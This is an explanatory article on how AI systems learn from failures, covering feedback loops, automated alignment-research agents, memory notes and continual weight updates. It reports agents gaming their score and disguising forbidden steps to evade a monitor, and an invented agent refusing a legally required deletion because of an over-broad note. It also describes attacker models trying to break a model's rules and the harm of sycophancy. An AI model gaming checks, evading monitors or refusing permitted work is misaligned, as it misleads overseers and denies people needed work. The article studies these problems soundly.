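If users like a harmful response, more data will not help. Suppose users rate 700 out of 1,000 flattering replies positively, but only 550 out of 1,000 honest ones. With ten million ratings, the company would know both rates very precisely, but flattery would still score higher. More frequent updates would make matters worse. At one update every two hours, training could take about 60 steps in the wrong direction during the five days that OpenAI needed to notice the problem and withdraw its update.

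Other harms barely show up in the ratings. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week, and one message in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Of 500 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 350,000 people. Even if they all rated the responses wisely, their ratings would be only about one in 10,000. Somebody in a manic episode may also be delighted with a chatbot that endorses her plans, and people who later regret it may never go back to change their rating.

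Asking users later might help, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later feedback would catch an impulsive resignation that the user regrets within a month. But it would lengthen the correction delay by at least the time the company waits before asking, and it would still miss anyone who stopped using the product because of what happened.

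### How much of the engineers' work agents can do

In each of these episodes, people still had to carry out most of the correction loop. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which AI agents took over the search for a training method. An earlier agent called A3 had reduced sycophancy and some other safety failures with little human help (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, *A3*, March 2026).

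The experiment covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and inventing facts. For each, people chose three to five public tests and a small language model that did badly on them. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's responses. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the score before they tried again.

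The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests, which rewards methods that work on every test. The geometric mean of n results is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

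According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests. KataGo's training on a few kinds of ring had a similar weakness.

A model that learns to resist false statements may start to contradict everything. In the winning method for deception, the agent guarded against this overcorrection by building pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. For example, one prompt gave Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gave Sydney. The model had to correct the false version and carry on from the true one, so it gained nothing by contradicting both.

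Anthropic also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. But being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and an agent costs about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher.

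In a trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the score used in this comparison. That score covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's own training had to deal with many others.

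The fixes had side effects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper's later and more cautiously titled version, reports that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures. Five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. The check for lost abilities did not flag the drops because it could reliably detect only those of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

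Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step to evade the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent that optimized harder for its score might hide its cheating better.

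*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more basic worry that, on tasks where success is hard to judge, automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by working only on failures that existing tests can measure. But people still have to choose what to measure, as the GPT-4o update shows. One of the sycophancy tests in the experiment dates from 2023, but OpenAI had no such test in its approval process when it released the update two years later. An agent told to improve the scores that OpenAI was watching in April 2025 would have had no reason to reduce flattery, and might have increased it.

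As a next step, the researchers suggest a tool that would build a test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. That could save engineers weeks of work, but somebody would still have to recognise the first few examples as failures. Some of OpenAI's testers came close to doing so before the release, but they could say only that the model felt slightly off.

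## Language-model agents that keep notes on their failures

Cursor and OpenAI improved their models by changing the weights. An agent built on a language model can also improve with fixed weights, by keeping notes on its failures in an external memory. This is the clearest case of a deployed system learning from its own experience without retraining.

The agent attempts a task, and its software saves a log of what it did. The agent then receives a verdict of success or failure, and sometimes the right answer. The model reads the log and the feedback, then writes and stores a short lesson. When a similar task comes up, a search adds the lesson to the model's input, where it can change what the model does. The lesson can be ready for use less than a minute after the verdict.

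This approach began with two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down what went wrong after a failure and reads the note before trying again. ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues, draws general rules from a set of training tasks and applies them to new tasks. Researchers now use both mainly for comparison, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou reran them on newer models in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Google's Gemma 4 succeeded 73% of the time without memory, 98% with Reflexion and 97% with ExpeL. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 29% to 47% with Reflexion but fell to 7% with ExpeL.

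### Verdicts and corrections at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job*, published in July 2026, tests whether the feedback that agents get in ordinary work is enough to learn from. The paper comes from The Memory Company, which makes the memory system used in the test.

The 97 tasks are from the banking part of τ-bench, a public benchmark. In each one, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and looks up or changes records in the bank's database. It doesn't know the bank's rules in advance and has to find them by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the right state.

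The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before starting the second of four rounds. The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first had no memory. The second was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. After a failure, the third also received the exact sequence of actions that would have solved the task. All three could search the policy documents, so the comparison isolates what the notes add to document search.

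The agent writes its notes only after the conversation has ended, so that a confident mistake halfway through cannot enter the memory. Each note has the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action", along with a question that a future agent might search for. After a failure without a correction, the agent may record what to avoid but must not guess the right action. If there is a correction, the software shows the agent where its actions differed from it and rejects any note that omits a decisive detail, such as a product name or an amount. In later conversations, the agent gets a reminder at the start to search the memory, but it has to do the search itself.

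The table gives the results for Mistral Large, an open-weights model. The last column is a count from the paper's task-by-task results.

| Version | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in each of the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 3 |
| Notes from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 7 |
| Notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 10 |

With Mistral, notes from corrections raised the success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, and notes from verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, notes from corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, also 1.6 times the baseline. The researchers didn't test Sonnet with notes from verdicts alone, to save money. In the first round, the three versions of Mistral solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. In the fourth round, the version with corrections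 solved 23.

Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, compared with 5 with verdicts alone. However, it solved 3 of the 22 in the first round, before it had any notes on them. It solved another 6 for the first time in the last round, so the experiment couldn't show whether that improvement would have lasted. It solved 10 others but failed them again in a later round. Over all tasks, Mistral repeated a success in the next round 65% of the time with corrections, hardly more than the 61% without memory. It did so 88% of the time with notes from verdicts, perhaps because those notes mostly record solutions it had been able to find by itself. Sonnet repeated its successes more often than Mistral did, 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without memory.

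The share of tasks that Mistral solved in all four rounds did not improve, staying at 3.1% in every version. *Learning on the Job* points out that this measure cannot show learning from a first failure, because a task that the agent fails in the first round can never count. That is a fair defence, and the last column of the table avoids the problem by ignoring the first round.

In the first round, notes on one task apparently did little to help the agent with different ones. By the last tasks of that round, its memory contained notes on most of the others, yet it succeeded about as often as without memory. The researchers suspect that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule, and they did not test new types of task.

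The memory may therefore be just a store of answers. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation, and that the notes also help a different model. When Mistral read Sonnet's notes, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above what it achieved with its own notes. Sonnet's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. When one model had solved a task that the other never solved alone, its notes enabled the other to solve it about 31% of the time. This was true in both directions, but one direction covers only seven tasks.

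So one agent can learn from another's experience without retraining. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so a stored answer to one of them would help it too. The results are good evidence that notes help when the same kind of case comes back, but they provide little evidence about whether notes help with new kinds.

### The deleted folder

Suppose an agent looks after a small company's server. (This example is invented.) Someone asks it to delete the old test folders, and it deletes one called "orders_tmp" because the name looks temporary. In fact the company's web shop was using it. An employee restores the folder from a backup and tells the agent what happened. The agent writes:

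> WHEN asked to delete a test folder, THEN first check whether any program has used it in the past week. Don't rely on the name, because "orders_tmp" was live.

A month later, somebody asks the agent to delete the test folder "invoices_tmp". The request shares several words with the note, so the search finds it. The agent checks the folder, sees that a program used it that morning, and asks before doing anything. The note has prevented a repeat of the mistake, even with a folder the agent had never seen.

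The next request is "The server is nearly full, can you make some room?" The agent does a keyword search of its memory, which ranks several notes about full disks above the one about test folders, so the agent never sees that note and deletes another live folder. A search by meaning would probably do better, since making room often involves deleting things, but the note would still have to outrank the others. The agent might also not search at all, because the request looks routine.

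An agent would be safer if it searched its notes just before running the delete command, because the danger at that point is the same however the request was worded. Better still, developers could make the software refuse to delete any recently used folder. This check doesn't require a search, but developers have to write it.

Suppose the agent had instead written "Never delete folders on the server." An employee asks it to erase a folder of expired customer records that the company is legally required to delete. The folder contains only those records, but the agent refuses because of its note. A test that counted only wrongful deletions would give the agent a perfect score, even though the note blocks a safe and necessary action.

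### What has to go right

For a note to prevent a repeat, somebody or something has to notice the failure, the lesson has to identify its cause, the search has to find the note, and the model has to act on it. The chance of avoiding the repeat is therefore

P(avoided) = P(noticed) × P(cause right) × P(found) × P(acted on)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90%, the product is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, so about a third of the failures that the agent would otherwise repeat still happen. (This leaves out failures that the agent avoids by luck.)

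Frontier models do very well when they only have to act on a record of what they did before. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Claude models played Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a hidden grid. When the input included a record of their earlier shots, at most 0.5% of their shots repeated an earlier one. Without the record, 77% to 91% did. The record was exact and always in the input, and the models didn't have to work out the cause of any failure.

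Working out the cause of a failure can be much harder. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) had agents retry visual puzzles that they had already brought to a dead end. None of the 126 retries succeeded, with or without memory, and 79% ended in the same dead end as before. The puzzles had become unsolvable because the agents had used up the free holes. All 24 summaries of the failures gave a different cause, such as a click that did not register, and 15 included an instruction to carry on with the failed attempt. Searching the memory better would not have helped, because it did not contain the right lesson.

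This kind of mistake is likely when an agent is told only whether it succeeded. If it fails after 30 actions, it has to guess which of them caused the failure. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. They used another language model to judge what had gone wrong in 355 such failures.

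| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was valid but did not apply | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid note | 45 |
| The agent followed one note and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any note | 171 |

Just over half of the failures involved a note that the agent had followed. In one, the agent followed a rule that a task with a lamp was finished once an object was beside the lit lamp. The rule contradicted the log the agent had drawn it from, but the agent could no longer see the log. Another 171 failures had no link to any note. Agents vary from run to run, so some failures with memory are due to chance.

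An agent sometimes fails to follow a correct note even when it has been told to. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instructions said that training a model for 100 passes through the data caused overfitting and that it should not test this again. The agent tested it again at least six times. The paper attributes this partly to the limited input and partly to the agent's habit of deciding that this time the circumstances were different.

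*DeepEdu-F* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often similar failures recur in an agent that adds lessons as it works. The agent failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 81% of those failures closely resembled at least one later failure. Storing a lesson therefore does not guarantee that the agent will avoid a similar mistake. The lessons may still have helped, since the count leaves out any failures they prevented.

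### Who supplies the verdict

In *Learning on the Job*, a program checked every attempt against the right answer, without error or delay. Real feedback is often late, missing or wrong, and the paper sets that problem aside. It suggests that in practice an automatic check, a human reviewer or a customer confirming that a problem is solved could judge the attempts, and an expert could supply the corrections.

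In the folder example, an employee had to notice that the web shop was broken, trace the fault to a missing folder, connect it with the agent and explain the mistake. These are the detection and diagnosis steps of the engineers' correction loop. The notes replaced retraining and rollout, which saves weeks, but the loop still needed a person. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores lessons in small weight updates instead of notes, and acknowledges that this too depends on the agent itself, a grader or a user detecting the mistake first.

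An agent that judges its own work could remove the need for a person to do so, but if failures are rare, even a fairly good judge produces many false lessons. In a hypothetical example, an agent does 1,000 jobs and fails at 50. It recognises 80% of its failures but also wrongly counts 5% of its 950 successes as failures. It would then write 40 justified warnings and about 48 unjustified ones, so more than half of its new notes would warn against something that had worked.

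Automatic checks are more reliable where success is easy to define. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a website still responds after a deletion. Whether advice to a distressed user was harmful is much harder to check automatically. People still have to decide what to check for, as they did with the tests that missed GPT-4o's flattery.

Notes also usually take effect without the validation step, so an agent can follow a new note in its next task. This lets the agent learn quickly, but a bad lesson can do harm before anyone has looked at it. A company could have people approve every note, though this would slow the learning somewhat.

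### How notes get worse

As notes pile up, many systems have the model merge and rewrite them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this rewriting can make the notes useless. They tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it had already solved without notes. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it revise its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead summarised all the solutions in a single update, it still solved all 19.

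Choosing puzzles that the model had solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were luck. But performance also dropped when Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Stronger agents had similar trouble even when they could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked:

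| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, but by the end only Sonnet 5 was still doing better with it than without it, so memory would have looked like a clear success if the evaluation had stopped early.

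Part of the problem is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. In the folder example, the first note says when to check and what to check for. After being merged several times with other notes about deletion, it could easily shrink to "Avoid deleting folders". The agent would then refuse the safe request, even though nobody meant to write an over-broad note.

The obvious remedy is to keep the original logs. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with notes that it kept rewriting, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% with the raw logs. But logs take up far more room than notes, and eventually no longer fit into the model's input. Lee and colleagues combine the two by linking each lesson to its log, so that when a lesson seems doubtful, the agent can look up what happened. The average score across their tests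 was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links also cut the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%.

Wang and colleagues go further with an agent that discards each lesson after use, keeps only the logs, and writes new guidance for each task. On ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it kept them. The difference was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, 96.0% compared with 92.7%.

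Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because an agent that follows one leaves logs of the resulting behaviour and can later relearn the same mistake from them. Suppose the server agent obeys "Never delete folders" for a month and moves everything to an archive instead. Somebody then removes the note. When the agent next summarises its logs, it sees a month of archiving and may conclude that the company handles old folders this way. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence for such loops is still only a correlation between earlier and later lessons.

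### The view that notes and long inputs are enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that AI may not need to learn on the job the way people do. Training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has. Models also learn from their input, which he described as a somewhat weaker and more short-term version of human learning on the job. A person would need days or weeks to read an input of a million tokens. He said the two together "may just be enough" for AI that amounts to a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he was not certain.

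His best example is programming. A new employee may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can take the code as input and start work. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it lacks experience at their company. He also thinks making longer inputs possible is an engineering problem that needs no new research.

Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas, by contrast, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. The prediction doesn't specify whether notes, weight updates or something else would solve it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is closer to Amodei's position. He wrote that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

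*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a good case for notes, although it is more hopeful about learning in the weights. It argues that long inputs, good search and models that manage their own notes might achieve what human memory does by different means, just as aircraft fly with engines and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. These parts are also improving together. A better model diagnoses its failures better, writes clearer notes and is more likely to follow them, so many of the faults above could shrink without a change to the basic design.

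The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. He has tried for years to use language models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said they do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he cannot help them improve over time as he could an employee. He also noted that models perform worse on very long inputs. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter inputs than the model handles in deployment.

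A deeper objection is that notes cannot supply a skill the model lacks. The essay argues that learning from the input probably only recombines abilities the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. It compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and rely on diaries. A footnote adds that such people can still get better at motor skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror, without remembering that they practised. Reading about the practice in a diary would not give them the skill.

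The banking benchmark offers some support for this. *Learning on the Job* reports that even when researchers put the relevant documents directly into the input, the best models they had tested solved only about 40% of the tasks. With notes that included worked-out solutions, Sonnet 5 solved 48 of 97 tasks in the last round, so a good note can do more than state the facts. But it failed 35 of the tasks in every round, though some of those failures may have come from poor notes or poor searches.

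How much this matters depends on the hazard. The server agent could already check whether a folder was in use and lacked only a reason to do so, which a one-sentence note could supply. If a robotaxi misjudges the depth of floodwater, a note that the last flood was deeper than it looked could make the car stop sooner, but it would not make the car better at telling deep water from shallow.

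## Agents whose weights change while they work

A robotaxi needs new weights to get better at judging the depth of floodwater. A few experimental agents update their weights during use, without engineers retraining them, so a failure in the morning can change how the network handles a similar case in the afternoon.

Extra computing at the time of use doesn't always amount to learning. A model may answer a hard question better by trying it several times and choosing the most common answer, but this leaves the system unchanged. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses the term "continual learning" only when a system saves something to its memory or weights that affects its later behaviour.

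To update its weights from live work, an agent needs an assessment of each attempt, just as it does to write useful notes. It also needs a training program that runs alongside the working model, computing power for both, and a way to load new weights without interrupting users.

A harder problem is that each situation comes only once. In a laboratory, developers often let a model attempt the same task many times and reward the attempts that score above average. An agent that has just deleted a folder that was still in use cannot try other commands in the same situation, so it has to learn from one attempt without knowing whether another action would have gone better.

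Some methods train a model without any outside judgment of its answers. TTRL, one such method in the survey, derives its reward from the model's own answers to unlabelled questions. This may strengthen abilities the model already partly has. But if the model gets a question wrong in the same way nearly every time, this training will probably reinforce the mistake.

### How a new lesson damages an old one

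Suppose a driving network has a single weight, w, that sets how hard the car brakes. (Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and all the numbers here are invented.) The best value is 1 on ice and 3 in an emergency stop on a dry road. The error in each case is the squared distance from the best value:

ice error = (w − 1)²

dry error = (w − 3)²

The car has learned on ice, so w is 1, the ice error is 0 and the dry error is 4. Its training now moves on to dry roads. The slope of the dry error is 2(w − 3), which is −4 at the starting point. Training moves the weight against the slope, and with a step size of 0.25 the new value is

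w = 1 − 0.25 × (−4) = 2

The dry error has dropped from 4 to 1, but the ice error has risen from 0 to 1. If training continues on dry roads alone, w ends up at 3 and the ice error at 4. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. The training worked as designed, but its calculation included only dry roads, so it didn't account for the error that braking harder would cause on ice.

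Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. If half of the examples come from icy roads, the training step uses the average of the two slopes. At w = 1 the ice slope is 0, so the average is −2 and the step is half as long as it would be without replay.

| Training examples | w after one step | Ice error | Dry error | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads only | 2 | 1 | 1 | w = 3, with an ice error of 4 |
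| Half dry roads, half stored ice | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | w = 2, with both errors at 1 |

With one weight, replay can only find a compromise. A second weight, v, that acts only on dry roads makes a perfect solution possible. Braking on dry roads is then w + v, so w = 1 and v = 2 solve both tasks. But training on dry roads alone raises both weights equally, and a single step takes them to w = 2 and v = 1. The dry error is then 0, so training stops, although the car now brakes too hard on ice. With replay, the ice examples keep moving w back towards 1 and v rises to compensate, until training reaches the perfect solution. Large networks can have many more solutions of this kind.

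Replay protects only the skills covered by the stored data. If nobody kept the recordings from icy roads, or the company had to delete them for privacy reasons, training can erode the car's ability to drive on ice without warning. The car may then pass every test on dry roads but skid on icy ones.

### A model under constant attack

In *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could learn from its own work in this way. A developer connects an agent to the CLaaS server by changing one line of code. The server answers the agent's requests and saves each exchange, with a verdict, in a replay buffer. Meanwhile, a second processor uses random samples from the buffer to train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The server loads each new version of the adapter without stopping.

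The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. It had to obey several rules at once, such as never revealing a codeword, answering in formal English and refusing requests for code. A second model, the attacker, could send up to three messages per scenario to persuade it to break a rule, and learned after each message whether it had worked. The attacker won if it caused a single violation. The untrained model kept to its rules 54.3% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 27.2% of the time when it had three.

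The model went through 100 scenarios, once each, in five groups of 20. After each group the researchers saved the weights and tested them on all five groups. Success on groups that the model had not yet reached shows forward transfer, or how well its lessons carry over to new cases. To measure forgetting, the researchers took the model's best score on each earlier group and subtracted its score at the end:

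forgetting = average over groups 1 to 4 of (best score on the group − final score on the group)

If the model reached 80% on the first group and scored 74% on it at the end, for instance, it had forgotten 6 points.

For comparison, another version kept its weights fixed and had records of earlier attacks and verdicts in its input. The results are averages of nine runs.

| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Forgetting, in points | Final success on all groups |
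|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Records in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Weight updates, SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn only from a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure. SDPO learns much more from each attempt by using an explanation of what went wrong. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the explanation along with the same prompt as the working model, which changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to the words of a response. Training then shifts the working model's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the working model doesn't receive the explanation. This stores the correction in the weights, whereas it would otherwise last only while the explanation was in the input.

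Final success depended heavily on how long the server kept examples in its buffer. With SDPO, it was 45.3% when the server discarded each example after one update and 75.2% when it kept examples for up to 50 updates. With REINFORCE++, it rose from 31.2% to 43.9% as the limit increased from one update to 25, but training collapsed at 50.

Old examples are risky because earlier weights produced them. CLaaS corrects for this with a ratio:

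ρ = probability of the response under the current weights / its probability under the weights that produced it

If the current model is half as likely to give the response as the model that originally gave it, ρ is 0.5 and the example counts for half as much. CLaaS also limits how far an example with an extreme ratio can move the weights. When an example is too old, the two models can differ too much for these corrections to work. Cursor Tab avoids this problem because its many users supply fresh reactions for each step, but an agent with 100 cases has to reuse them.

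The buffer discards every example within 50 updates, so it helps the model learn more from recent experience but cannot stop it from forgetting what it learned last winter.

### How far the laboratory result carries

The gap between 75% and 24% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences in forgetting are less reliable. A single scenario counts for 5 points of a group's score. Forgetting is also measured from the best score, so lucky results inflate it, and even a model that never changed could appear to forget something.

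The version with fixed weights was also a weak baseline. Its input held only the latest records, up to 20,000 tokens, and it had no search. Unlike the agent in *Learning on the Job*, it did not condense the records into lessons. Fallah and colleagues have therefore shown that weight updates can work better than stored transcripts for a small model, but good notes might have done much better than the transcripts.

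Real service would be harder. In the study, a program told the model right after each message whether it had broken a rule, but a company whose chatbot gives away a secret may find out weeks later or never. The researchers also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the results don't show whether the model got worse at translation or arithmetic. Every training message came from an attacker, and the feedback identified it as an attack. A model could therefore do well by learning to treat all users as attackers, and the paper reports no results on harmless requests.

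The researchers chose the learning rate and the age limit for examples by trying different settings and keeping the ones that did best. When the learning rate was too high, the model collapsed within one or two groups. A deployed agent goes through its experience only once, so it cannot try out settings beforehand, and a bad setting would ruin the model while people were using it.

Each scenario in the experiment took 30 to 60 seconds, so the whole stream lasted only about one to two hours. A lesson the agent retains for that long may still be lost over six months of updates about other things.

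Better tests have begun to appear. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) introduce *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six fields, and say that no high-quality benchmark of improvement through experience existed before it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that existing tests don't show whether a system can do more with new information than repeat it. A system that has absorbed a change should also drop beliefs that the change made false, and bring up the new fact when a question only hints at it.

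### What an input can carry

Notes take less compute than weight changes and are easier to delete, so an agent should change its weights only when notes aren't enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) investigates when that happens. It compares eight methods across four kinds of change, mostly on the model that CLaaS used. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on the current, earlier and later stages.

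Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a list of tips. Four others retrain all the weights, either on examples or by reinforcement learning. Two of those four use self-distillation, in which the model learns from a version of itself. The last two compress information into small add-ons or temporary weight changes, and they added little.

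| What changes | Best results from changing the input | Best results from changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| New fields of work arrive, one after another | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next field | Final scores at or above the starting level in all three fields |
| Some facts change | Highest scores on the changed facts | Smaller gains |
| A faint pattern in financial reports shifts from year to year | No useful gain on later years | About 62% accuracy on later years |
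| The agent's own actions change the app it works in | Success on three-step jobs up from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success on three-step jobs up from 0% to 40.0%, in a smaller model |

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, and then biology questions. GEPA raised performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. So a model can forget without any change to its weights, because rewriting its instructions can also erase an old lesson. The obvious remedy is to keep separate instructions for each field and load the right ones. The experiment used a single set of instructions throughout, which makes the case for changing the weights look stronger than it is.

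The result on changed facts is less certain. The researchers took the facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. They also tested unchanged facts, to see whether an update damaged the model's knowledge of them. One self-distillation method seemed to do serious harm, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. But many of the changes in Wikipedia were only new formatting or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the damage disappeared, and so did most of the learning. Only two reinforcement-learning methods improved on the changed facts, reaching about 0.22 in the last month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

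In the financial test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each year had only 50 test reports, and near the end of the sequence only one later year remained for testing. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 predictions (62%) right about 6% of the time.

The last test, set in an imitation of Gmail, is closest to an agent's real work. The agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email, so each step depended on the earlier ones. Tips helped a model with 32 billion weights, and retraining helped one with 8 billion. But the retraining used a stronger agent's successes, so the smaller model wasn't learning from its own experience.

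*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. Its evidence supports the weaker claim that instructions work well for a lesson that fits in a few sentences, while weight updates look more promising for skills that take hundreds of examples to acquire. The researchers warn that larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may behave differently.

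### The case for learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards a model with frozen weights as an oddity. "All learning is continual," he says in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with his former student Khurram Javed. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is an approximation that it has to keep adjusting.

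*The World Is Bigger!* argues that an agent that is part of the environment it is trying to learn about is limited, however large it is. This is a reason to doubt that a bigger model could hold a good enough approximation to eventually stop learning.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that it can keep learning. The algorithm was designed mainly to counter loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Behdin and colleagues list this as a separate problem from forgetting, and a network can remain able to learn while losing what it knew. Sutton may turn out to be right, but continual backpropagation alone does not show that forgetting can be cured.

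Behdin and colleagues make the most careful version of the argument, which they limit to systems that cannot reach perfect behaviour but still receive a trustworthy reward in use. Such a system faces change from its own actions, the world around it, new goals that people set, and situations that nobody foresaw. If it stops learning, its performance declines until someone notices and retrains it. The argument excludes a program that plays checkers perfectly, because researchers have solved the game and the program has nothing left to learn.

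Their best real example besides Cursor Tab is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 it began using a system that decides which driver to send to which passenger and updates its estimates as results come in. Each decision moves a driver across the city, which affects the next decision. Lyft credits the system with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The conditions were favourable, because Lyft finds out quickly how each match went, and a poor match usually delays somebody by a few minutes. Trial and error is less suited to a hazard such as flooding, because the agent would lose cars while it learned.

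Behdin and colleagues also simulated a hinged rod that an agent had to swing upright and balance. They saved copies of the agent every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. On an ordinary hinge, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. When the hinge rusted over time, the copies got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough, while the agent that kept learning kept up. The researchers designed the example so that the hinge rusted too fast for the copies to keep up, and slower rust or more frequent copies would have narrowed the gap. Whether periodic retraining is enough depends on how much the world changes before each correction arrives. Monthly retraining may be enough for a fleet of cars whose brakes wear down over a year, but it is too slow for a road that freezes within an hour.

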